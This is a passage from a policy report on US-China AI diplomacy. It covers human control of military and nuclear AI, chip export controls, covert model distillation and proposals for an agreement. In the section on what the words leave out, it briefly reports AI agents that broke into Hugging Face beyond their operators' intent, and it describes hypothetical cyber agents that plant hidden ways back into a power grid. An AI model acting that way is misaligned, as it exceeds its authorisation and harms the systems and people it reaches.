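A drone that chose one truck to attack without asking anyone would break the rule in the first row. It would probably comply with the other two, because attacking one truck is unlikely to count as a "major" action, though Bessent did not define the term.

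His account is credible but limited. The Straits Times reported that he was beside Trump at the start of the meeting, and ten days before the interview he had named human judgment as one of the dialogue's subjects. But VOA found that no written statement from the talks confirms his account. Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that the White House did not respond when asked for further comment.

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. Its closest passage is Xi's call to keep AI under human control, which is broad enough to include weapons. But Xi had used nearly the same phrase at the White House on 24 September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), so it is poor evidence of a new promise about war. Xinhua also presents the call as Xi's view of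 what the countries should do, while Bessent described something both presidents had accepted.

Trump's remarks were vaguer than Bessent's. He announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference on 20 November but gave no details of their content or timing, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). The day before, he had told NBC that he and Xi both favoured some minimum limits on AI. When NBC asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會* (2026).

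The two presidents probably talked about the role of humans in military AI. But as far as the public evidence shows, China has committed in writing only to the Lima sentence and to human control of AI in general.

### Three jobs for a human

"Human involvement" can mean at least three arrangements. A person can authorise each strike. A person can watch the software and stop it if something looks wrong. Or a person can approve a plan in advance, with limits on place, time and type of target, and leave the software to carry it out.

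Suppose a commander sends 200 drones to destroy missile launchers along a coast, and they find 120 possible targets in ten minutes. An operator needs 30 seconds to study each image properly. If a human must authorise every strike, one operator can handle 20 targets in that time, so the commander needs six operators. If the drones attack unless someone objects within 30 seconds, one operator can still study only 20 targets, and the other 100 strikes go ahead unexamined. If the commander approves the whole plan in a single decision before take-off, nobody looks at any of the 120 targets.

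The same three jobs exist in nuclear warning, where the stakes are higher and the decisions fewer.

| Human's job | Drone swarm | Missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise | An operator approves each target | The president sees the warning and orders any response |
| Stop | The drones attack unless an operator objects | A response goes ahead unless the president cancels it |
| Approve a plan | The commander sets the area, time and targets before take-off | During a crisis, the president approves a response that software will launch if sensors detect nuclear explosions |

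All six arrangements in the table involve a human and would satisfy Bessent's sentence about launching an operation. The Lima sentence is stricter because it calls for human control of the decision, and a president who has four minutes to cancel a launch hardly has that. But a government that wanted to automate its response could claim that the president had made the decision earlier, by approving the plan.

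In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built something close to the last arrangement. Former Soviet officers have described a system called Perimeter, which leaders could switch on during a crisis. If it detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and lost contact with the top command, it gave a few officers in a deep bunker the authority to launch. The officers still had to act, but the judgment that war had started was automated.

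Human judgment is useful in missile warning because people know things that the sensors do not measure. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He was right, and investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from clouds.

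The chance that a missile alarm is real depends heavily on how tense the situation is, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In calm times, when the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in a million, an alarm means only about a 1% chance that missiles are coming. In a severe crisis, with a daily chance of one in a thousand, the same alarm means about a 91% chance. The software could take the crisis into account, but somebody would have to estimate how likely an attack was, and an error in that estimate could matter more than an improvement in the sensors.

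A serious rule would therefore have to specify what the human knows, how long they have, and what happens if they do nothing. The last point may be the easiest to write down. If no reply always meant no launch, failing to reach the president would delay a response but could not accidentally start a war.

### What the words leave out

Most military AI gives advice. It sorts intelligence, predicts an enemy's movements, and suggests targets or routes. An officer still gives the order, so these uses would not break either promise, even if the officer almost always agreed with the software.

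Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits reserved certain decisions for humans. He expects fatal mistakes to recur until a catastrophe forces everyone to reconsider. The false AI-generated report that sent American aircraft to intercept a Chinese ship was a warning. Humans were presumably involved at every stage, but they believed the report.

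Targeting advice raises the same problem on a larger scale. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that in the Gaza war they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds reviewing a person software had marked as a target, mainly to check that he was a man. The Israeli army disputed the account and said its analysts examined every target independently. If the officers were right, a human authorised each strike without adding much judgment, and at that pace one officer could approve about 180 targets an hour.

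Cyber operations fit Bessent's wording even less easily. A military AI agent might spend months moving through a rival's power grid, copying passwords and leaving hidden ways to return. It may be unclear whether that is a "military action", especially if an intelligence agency runs the agent, and nobody has "launched" anything until the power goes out. The agent could also cause damage its operators did not intend, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. A country that found one in its air-defence network would see it as preparation for war, whether or not a human had approved each step.

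A promise covering advice and cyber operations would affect almost everything a modern military does, and neither government has offered one. Adding a few specific exclusions to the Lima sentence would be more realistic. For example, each government could promise not to let autonomous agents enter the other's nuclear command systems. Intelligence services would find even that hard to accept, because they want to know what those systems are doing.

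### Why conventional weapons are harder

Bessent told CNBC that human involvement had nothing to do with competition. That is largely true of nuclear launch, where neither country gains much by removing the president from the decision, but much less true of drones and missiles, where the advantage often comes from removing the human.

Liao said China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. American planners also want speed, as well as large numbers of cheap weapons. In 2023, the Pentagon set out to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years, mainly to offset China's larger forces. Frudd reported that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, less than two months before the Shenzhen meeting. The new command would not necessarily contradict the promise, since a human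 could approve its plans, but its name suggests that the US military intends to keep autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon has also resisted suppliers' limits on how it uses AI. In early 2026, it broke with Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to be able to use them for any lawful purpose.

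Both militaries are preparing for a possible war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan, according to Xinhua. The American commander in the Pacific said in 2024 that he wanted to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones to slow an invasion while other forces arrived. Each side would try to jam the other's radio links. A drone that needs permission for every strike cannot attack once it loses contact, while one with an approved plan can continue. An agreement to require permission would therefore help whichever side was better at jamming or less dependent on drones. Neither president is likely to accept a rule that might weaken his forces around Taiwan.

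Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because a military that revealed exactly when its drones act alone would show its enemy how to confuse them. A new setting or software update can also switch a drone from waiting for an operator's approval to choosing its own targets. This change is usually invisible from outside, including to the satellites that can count missile silos. An inspector who examined the drone could learn only how it was configured that day.

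Limits on autonomy in conventional weapons resemble the restraint game described earlier, in which a country gains by ignoring the limits while its rival complies. The rival also might not discover the cheating until the first hours of a war. Human control of nuclear launch is closer to the safeguards game, because each country is safer when a human controls the other's missiles and would want human control of its own whatever the other does.

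### Positions at the UN and elsewhere

The two governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years, in a group of experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can stop it from agreeing on a treaty.

China has sounded more willing to ban such weapons. In April 2018, it told the group that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But its definition covered only weapons that were lethal, operated without any human control throughout their task, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately, and learned in ways that exceeded human expectations. Few militaries would want such a weapon, and a drone that chose its own targets would fall outside the definition if it could be switched off.

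The United States defines autonomous weapons more broadly and applies a weaker rule to them. A Pentagon directive updated in 2023 covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a human does not have to approve each strike. Senior officials must review many such weapons before the military develops or fields them. American diplomats have preferred the directive's wording to "meaningful human control", which many other countries want in a treaty, and have argued for voluntary practices under existing law.

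The difference between American and Chinese definitions of autonomy may matter little in practice. American officials would call a drone swarm with an approved plan autonomous and could allow it after a review. Chinese officials could say the same swarm was not fully autonomous because somebody could recall it. Each government could keep the swarm and say that a human was involved.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of conferences on the responsible use of military AI, with voluntary declarations instead of treaty talks. Countries have not moved steadily towards agreement at these conferences since 2023.

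| Occasion | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague conference, February 2023 | Endorsed the declaration | Endorsed the declaration |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | In favour | Abstained |
| Seoul conference, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, late 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| A Coruña conference, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

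The Seoul declaration included a passage on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse the declaration but accepted a similar sentence from Biden two months later. Its refusal may have had more to do with the rest of the document, or with who wrote it, than with the nuclear passage. A bilateral statement let Beijing deal with Washington as an equal without joining a project led by American allies.

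UN Secretary-General António Guterres has wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In November he still called autonomous weapons politically unacceptable and said countries must ban them, according to Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026). Given the American vote in 2025 and China's narrow definition, neither country is likely to accept the ban he wants.

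### Are unchecked promises worth having?

A public promise can change what a military does even if other countries cannot verify it. Officers write doctrine, the official guidance on how to fight, and lawyers and engineers turn it into training and technical requirements. A Chinese or American officer who thinks a proposed system gives software too much authority can object more easily if the president has already ruled that out. Engineers who know that a human must approve a launch will build a screen that gives that person enough information and a procedure that waits for an answer, and these choices are expensive to reverse.

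Domestic law can then set some of the limits that a treaty would. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgment in American military AI, Frudd reported, though Congress has not passed them. A promise to Xi could help the bills' supporters by weakening the argument that China would never accept similar limits. No independent legislature or court can hold China's military to such a promise, but its officers take the leader's public statements seriously.

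The end of the Cold War offers a hopeful precedent. In 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships, and Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar promises. Both countries removed thousands of weapons from their forces without a treaty or inspections. The promises worked because commanders no longer had much use for many of the weapons and both leaders feared losing track of them as the Soviet Union fell apart. The United States later complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises.

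The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States, which had already ended its own programme, had little idea of the scale. A promise about autonomous weapons would be at least as easy to break secretly, because a country would only need to change the software.

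A vague promise can also do harm when everyone keeps it. Politicians may think they have dealt with military AI and stop asking about target lists or warning software. A government can call a system safe because an operator approves each target, even if that operator is tired and approving 180 an hour, and the operator takes the blame when the system fails. If one country takes "involved" to mean that a human approves every strike and the other takes it to mean that a human approves a plan, the stricter country may feel cheated in a crisis, even though its rival kept the promise as it understood it.

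The nuclear promise withstands these objections better than the wider one because each leader would keep a power he already wants, and the decision is rare enough for a human to give it real attention. The promise would be stronger if it also covered the software that informs the decision. In their Shenzhen declaration, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). They could discuss the software there. The newspaper rejected three-way arms negotiations as unfair to China, whose arsenal is much smaller, and Trump told Reuters that an agreement limiting nuclear weapons would be very hard for him, 張 reported. Talks on how each country handles a false warning would not require any of them to give up weapons.

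Liao said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war, and he wanted governments to do this "homework" before a real error occurred. For conventional weapons, that is more useful than another general declaration. American and Chinese officers could work through the same invented cases without describing any real weapons. A drone swarm might lose contact near Taiwan, for example, or an intelligence report might name the wrong ship. For each case, the officers would say who must decide and what the software should do if nobody answers.

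## Chips, copied models and the pace of development

The United States and China could hold talks about false missile warnings without giving up any weapons. Disputes over chips, copied models and the pace of development are harder to settle because they are about who leads in AI. Chinese developers have less computing power when Washington keeps advanced chips from them. The American lead narrows when a Chinese company copies skills from an American model, while a common limit on development could preserve that lead. In each case, one government would have to give up something its rival would gain, as in the restraint game described earlier.

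### What the chip controls restrict

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. By the autumn of 2026, exporters needed a licence to send them to about 40 countries, or anywhere if the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had advised that selling computing power was not an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology.

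The department released a rule against most such rentals on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know the centre provides companies from China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries with more than a set amount of computing power.

That amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance". The department calculates a chip's score by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* estimates that it is about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Providers cannot avoid the threshold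 by dividing a customer's work among several sites, because linked data centres count as one.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes several other provisions:

- Data centres that already rent this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027.
- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.
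- The rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of country tiers that the Trump administration had never enforced. The old rule's control on exporting model weights ends with it, so American export law is now much stricter about chips than about the models that companies train on them.

The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, and it does not currently cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. It may face a legal challenge. The department had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The House passed the bill in January, but it has not become law, and WilmerHale's lawyers think it is unclear whether the department can impose the whole rule without that law.

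### How much the rule could slow China

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI computing, and a third of the computing that could train its most advanced models. That third equals about 1.2 million H100s. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thought rentals could reach a quarter of the total by the end of 2026.

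In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented computing that the rule stops would delay China's growth in frontier computing by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would therefore delay it by five or six months, and stopping a fifth by just over two. The delay in Chinese models' capabilities would probably be shorter, because their developers can learn from American models.

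Much depends on how well the United States enforces its chip controls, and the signs are mixed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known opponent of the controls, resigned on 12 November in a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over suspected chip diversion. Trump then pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him, and it did. But the Commerce Department has since put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and Nvidia has reportedly stopped server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. According to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*, Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer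 it expected to divert them.

### The H200

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, AsiaOne reported. The H200 is a step below Nvidia's best chips. Trump agreed to allow H200 sales to China after meeting Xi in Busan, and the US government was to take 25% of the revenue. Since January, officials have considered each licence application separately.

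Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. It then stopped shipping them, and its interim chief executive gave no reason, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Bessent blamed "a paucity of orders" from Chinese companies while China builds its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. That explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because sales of $2.4 billion in three months are substantial and Chinese companies apparently want the chips, at least abroad. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in South-East Asia. The Commerce Department returned those applications without acting on them. Beijing may have discouraged purchases at home, as it did with a weaker Nvidia chip in 2025.

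### Security or containment?

The Commerce Department argues that renting a chip gives a Chinese company the same capability as buying one, so the same limits should apply. The broader security argument is that a cluster of chips that trains a model to write ordinary software can also train one to find flaws in an enemy's networks, and a seller cannot tell in advance which it will be used for. Bessent told Congress in September that it mattered "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", Yeni Şafak reported.

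China's foreign ministry says Washington is "overstretching the concept of national security" to suppress China's high-tech industries, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. The ministry also objects to "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that American law now applies to a deal between a Chinese customer and a Malaysian data centre. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

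The two descriptions are compatible. A control that slows Chinese military AI by limiting large-scale computing also slows Chinese companies with no connection to the military. The exemption for recommendation systems suggests that officials tried to spare some ordinary business. But American politicians also speak openly about keeping the lead. The Senate called its December hearing on export controls "Protecting America's AI Advantage" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The US government's share of H200 revenue also makes the controls look partly commercial.

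Americans disagree about whether the controls protect the lead. Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market in which to improve its chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Chinese analysts make a similar prediction in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. One says Huawei's chips can already handle many tasks involved in running existing models. Training new models is harder, and another analyst says China's remaining bottleneck is the most advanced chip-making machines.

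The American side left these controls out of its incident-channel proposal in September, probably because Beijing would have asked for chips in return for agreeing. Washington had shown "zero appetite" for easing controls, as The Standard's *Constructive detente, enduring rivalry* put it, so the proposal would have failed. Keeping the controls separate from the channel also meant that a new chip rule would not automatically end the channel. China lost little by accepting, since it could still object to the controls elsewhere.

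Trump may soon have less freedom to bargain over chips. One bill in Congress would let lawmakers block licences for sales to China, and another would require location tracking in advanced chips. The Business Times notes that such laws would prevent a future president from trading away the controls.

### How one model learns from another

A company short of chips can save some of the cost of research by learning from a stronger model. In distillation, the stronger model is called the teacher and the new one the student. The process usually works as follows:

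1. The developer collects many questions about a skill the student should learn, such as fixing software.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, including any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers one fragment at a time, adjusting the student's weights to make its predictions closer to the teacher's text.
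5. It tests the student and writes more questions on whatever the student still does badly.

Companies routinely use this method to make cheaper versions of their own models, and it can work very well. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported training a medium-sized Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1 model. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems from an American mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model by trial and error instead.

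Washington objects to companies doing this secretly with a competitor's model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which could pass for ordinary use.

If each answer contained 1,000 tokens, the collection would total 16 billion. Moonshot says it used about 15.5 trillion tokens for the first stage of training its Kimi K2 model, almost a thousand times as many. Copying on this scale could teach a model valuable skills late in its training, but a company would still need its own data, engineers and computers to build the model.

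### The charge of theft

Güldoğan (2026) reported that in July Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations against Chinese firms whose "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks" amounted to intellectual property theft. A company on the list needs a licence to receive American technology. Sanctions could also freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it.

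His wording in July allowed for legitimate distillation. By September he was telling Congress that Chinese models "distill from the US models, which is a polite scientific word for steal", Yeni Şafak reported. The same month, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, an accusation Beijing called groundless.

The public evidence is substantial but one-sided. Anthropic published totals and said it had identified the companies partly by matching network addresses, but outsiders cannot examine the account records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. A Chinese model calling itself Claude is weak evidence of copying, because text written by American chatbots is all over the internet. Large-scale copying probably took place, but it is much less clear how much of any Chinese model's ability came from it.

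The law is also unsettled on whether this kind of copying is theft. It usually breaks the terms that customers accept when they open an account. But American copyright law requires a human author, so a chatbot's answers may have no copyright to infringe, and a company suing over trade secrets would have to explain what was secret about answers it sold. American developers are in an awkward position too, because they trained their models on vast amounts of other people's writing. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

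A joint rule against covert distillation could be written to apply equally to both countries, but it would mostly restrain Chinese companies for as long as American models are better sources to copy from. Beijing might become more interested if Chinese companies had valuable closed models of their own to protect. Tighter chip controls make copying more attractive because they make it more expensive to discover the same methods independently. ChinaTalk points out that a company that copies still needs chips, because running a distilled model for many customers takes a lot of computing power.

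### Access by nationality

Another way to stop copying is to restrict who may use a model. In September 2025, Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies from its services, wherever they operated. A suspension in June 2026 cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's strongest models.

US export law has long applied a similar rule to some foreign nationals. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the law can count this as an export to the engineer's home country.

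Nationality is a poor guide to what someone will do with a model, though it is easy to write into a rule. The June suspension applied to a British hospital's security team as well as to a Chinese developer, but not to American criminals. People who open accounts under false names to copy models can also lie about their nationality. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, so a strict version of the rule would obstruct the companies it is meant to protect.

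A rule that restricts access to AI models by nationality makes cooperation with China difficult because no safeguard China adopts can satisfy it. If Washington instead restricts a model because of what it can do, a Chinese hospital can get access by proving its identity and purpose.

### Calls to slow down

In 2026, employees and leaders of AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work within the companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

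The companies cannot easily slow development on their own. A company that slows down may lose customers to its rivals, and an agreement among competitors to hold back products could break American antitrust law. They would need Washington's support, and probably some assurance about China.

Neither government has offered it. Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. Bessent told Congress that the administration wanted "the optimal growth rate", balancing innovation and security, but he did not say what that rate was. Beijing had already dismissed the companies' calls as fear-mongering. On 18 November, the day before he met Trump in Shenzhen, Xi told business leaders that large AI models had "emerged in large numbers" and reached millions of households, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen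 summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026). He called for closer coordination on AI, evidently more to spread the technology than to restrain it.

### Negotiating from a lead

Bessent has argued since May that China is willing to talk because the United States is ahead. In June he told the Economic Club of New York that "we have to stay ahead" for that reason (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He ranked a Chinese lead as the biggest risk from AI, above safety and job losses. If he is right about why China is willing to talk, chip controls help diplomacy by preserving the US lead.

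Some evidence supports this. Chinese officials became more worried about AI after Anthropic announced Mythos, which China could not use. A country facing a capability it lacks has good reason to ask for a warning system.

But agreeing to talk is much easier than agreeing to limits. A country that is behind will resist any rule that keeps it there, and almost any limit on pace favours one side. Suppose the United States has 10 units of computing power for frontier models and China has 3. The table shows the most each could have a year later under three possible rules.

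| Rule | United States | China | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither may add any | 10 | 3 | China stays far behind |
| Each may grow by half | 15 | 4.5 | The gap grows from 7 to 10.5 |
| Each may grow to 12 | 12 | 12 | The United States loses its lead |

China has refused such terms before. In 1963 it denounced the treaty banning most nuclear tests as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly, and it tested its own bomb the next year. Japan did accept an inferior position in the 1922 naval treaty, which allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. In return, the Americans and British promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japan came to resent the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty.

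The Japanese case suggests that a lagging country may accept a limit for a time if it gets something valuable in return. China would most want chips, which Washington refuses to offer. Bessent may therefore be right that the American lead makes China willing to negotiate, but the same lead rules out an agreement on the pace of development. The lead matters less for an incident channel, because a warning about a stray AI agent is useful to whichever country is behind.

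### Do these disputes spoil cooperation elsewhere?

The November chip rule came 52 days after Xi's state visit ended with an agreement on the AI dialogue and incident channel. The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also manages the AI talks with China.

Washington had made AI promises with Beijing close to new chip controls twice before.

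| US tightens chip controls | Nearest promise on AI | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold AI talks, 15 November 2023 | 29 days |
| 2 December 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control of nuclear weapons, 16 November 2024 | 16 days |
| 16 November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on a dialogue and incident channel, 25 September 2026 | 52 days |

Neither earlier promise collapsed because of the controls. The Geneva talks went ahead, and China did not withdraw the nuclear statement. But these promises were easy to keep, and Chinese complaints about technology restrictions took up part of the only Geneva meeting. Chip disputes may do harm by using up time in meetings that both sides still attend.

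That could happen again. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* predicted that the disagreement would affect the first AI dialogue. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule contradicted understandings between the two presidents. Beijing has less reason to trust a new understanding if it believes Washington has already broken one.

So far China has kept the disputes separate. On 24 November, a week after threatening countermeasures, it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony. It had imposed the curbs in 2024 to retaliate for an earlier round of chip controls, and could have retaliated again by letting the suspension lapse on 27 November. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing was preventing the AI dispute from spilling over into the trade truce,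 but "retains a re-escalation switch" if the next chip measure goes further, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

Other analysts were cautious after Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump and Xi’s show of friendship is good for markets* reported Alison Szalwinski of The Asia Group as saying that neither country wanted to restart the trade war but that technology and export controls would keep pushing them towards competition. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cited analysts who thought the chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington would test the détente.

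The incident channel is more vulnerable to these disputes than the promises on military AI are, because it depends on officials answering messages and sharing information, and Beijing could suspend it at almost no economic cost. But Beijing could retaliate over chips more powerfully by restricting minerals and market access, and cutting off AI warnings would also leave Chinese hospitals and banks less protected.

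The separation will be hardest to maintain early in 2027. China's suspension of its mineral curbs now expires on 10 January, the same day as the tariff truce, and foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies must have their American licences by 17 February.

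## What form an agreement could take, and how it could be checked

The main forms an agreement could take, from least to most demanding, are exchanging information, adopting similar rules in parallel, making political declarations, and accepting binding limits that the other side can check. A less demanding agreement would be easier to keep if a dispute over chips or minerals breaks out again early in 2027, but it would also do less to reduce the dangers.

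| Form | What each government does | Trust needed | Disclosure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Describes risks, incidents and safety methods | Very little, because each side can doubt what it hears | Whatever it chooses to share |
| Parallel rules | Sets its own safeguards and explains them | Little, because each acts for its own reasons | The rules, and some sign that companies follow them |
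| Political declaration | States a position jointly with the other | A good deal, if either side relies on it | Almost none |
| Binding limits with verification | Accepts a restriction and lets the other check | Little, if the checks work | Facts about chips, data centres and models |

An agreement can rely on disclosure instead of trust. The promises on human control of weapons don't require either military to disclose anything, so each has to take the other's word. Data centre inspectors would learn a great deal, but a government could use their findings even if it expected its rival to cheat.

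A declaration can also record what both sides already intended to do. MacCarthy and Schonander interpret the Lima statement on nuclear weapons this way. In their view, Biden and Xi negotiated when and where to announce it, but each had his own reasons for keeping humans in control.

The two governments differ in what they can promise on behalf of their companies. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) explains that China already requires models to be registered and tested. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump's June order asks American developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it, but compliance is voluntary and the order rules out compulsory licensing. CAISI, the American testing office, has testing agreements with five companies,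 any of which could withdraw.

A binding limit would require new American law. A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Trump could sign an executive agreement without the Senate's approval, but his successor could drop it.

### How much to ask for

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, proposes the most demanding agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as wanting agreements that put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". The best argument for this goal is that talking does not stop anyone from building a dangerous model. A country in the lead can accept a small restriction in exchange for restrictions on a rival whose system for testing frontier models is less developed. McGuire also wants tighter export controls and thinks they would not prevent cooperation on safety.

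A country could gain by cheating on McGuire's proposal, as in the restraint game, so it would need verification. McGuire seems to regard the proposal as a distant goal. VOA reported that he told a panel the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

Paul Triolo, the consultant who suggested a trigger for incident alerts, wants a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biological security, military escalation by autonomous systems, model theft, and use by non-state actors. Officials can share facts through a warning channel, but they also need to know in advance which acts the other side would consider intolerable, because they cannot work that out in the middle of a crisis. Two of these red lines would be difficult because both governments' own intelligence services have reasons to carry out cyber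 operations and steal models.

MacCarthy and Schonander think even Triolo's plan is too ambitious for the next talks. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare methods without bargaining, and would put off discussing red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. They cite the 2024 Geneva meeting, where the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade.

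Chan's proposal lies between these positions. His non-binding guidelines would give companies in both countries the same list of cyber, chemical and biological tasks to refuse. No legislature would have to approve the list, and officials could revise it as models improved. But MacCarthy and Schonander say the talks should not aim at "a binding treaty, or even shared norms", which seems to rule out a common list too.

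Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" would have each country work on AI safety out of self-interest, whatever the other did, and use talks to learn faster. He thinks it matters more that both get better at building AI safely than that they do the same things, because even the best scientists don't yet know how to keep increasingly powerful systems safe. He would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. If Chinese officials offered safety measures only in exchange for chips, he would refuse.

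Sheehan distinguishes trust in the other side's intentions from confidence that it understands the risks. An American expert can't verify a Chinese official's claim to take a risk "very seriously", but can usually tell in conversation whether the official has thought about it. In the safeguards game, Washington needed to see more than a 40% chance of Chinese compliance before adopting safeguards was worthwhile. A good technical meeting could be enough if it raised Washington's estimate from 30% to 50%, even without a promise from either side.

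The analysts disagree about three things:

- **Common or separate rules.** Triolo and Chan want the two countries to agree on some content, while MacCarthy, Schonander and Sheehan would let each write its own.
- **The order of trust and commitments.** MacCarthy and Schonander think that commitments have to wait for trust. Chan thinks that a narrow commitment needs very little of it.
- **Time.** Gradual confidence-building suits slow dangers, but open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by only months. Sheehan concedes that his approach may prove insufficient.

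MacCarthy, Schonander, McGuire and Sheehan want to keep chips out of the safety talks. Other Americans oppose the talks altogether. Semafor reported in May that some sceptics thought a dialogue could backfire, and that the disagreement did not follow party lines.

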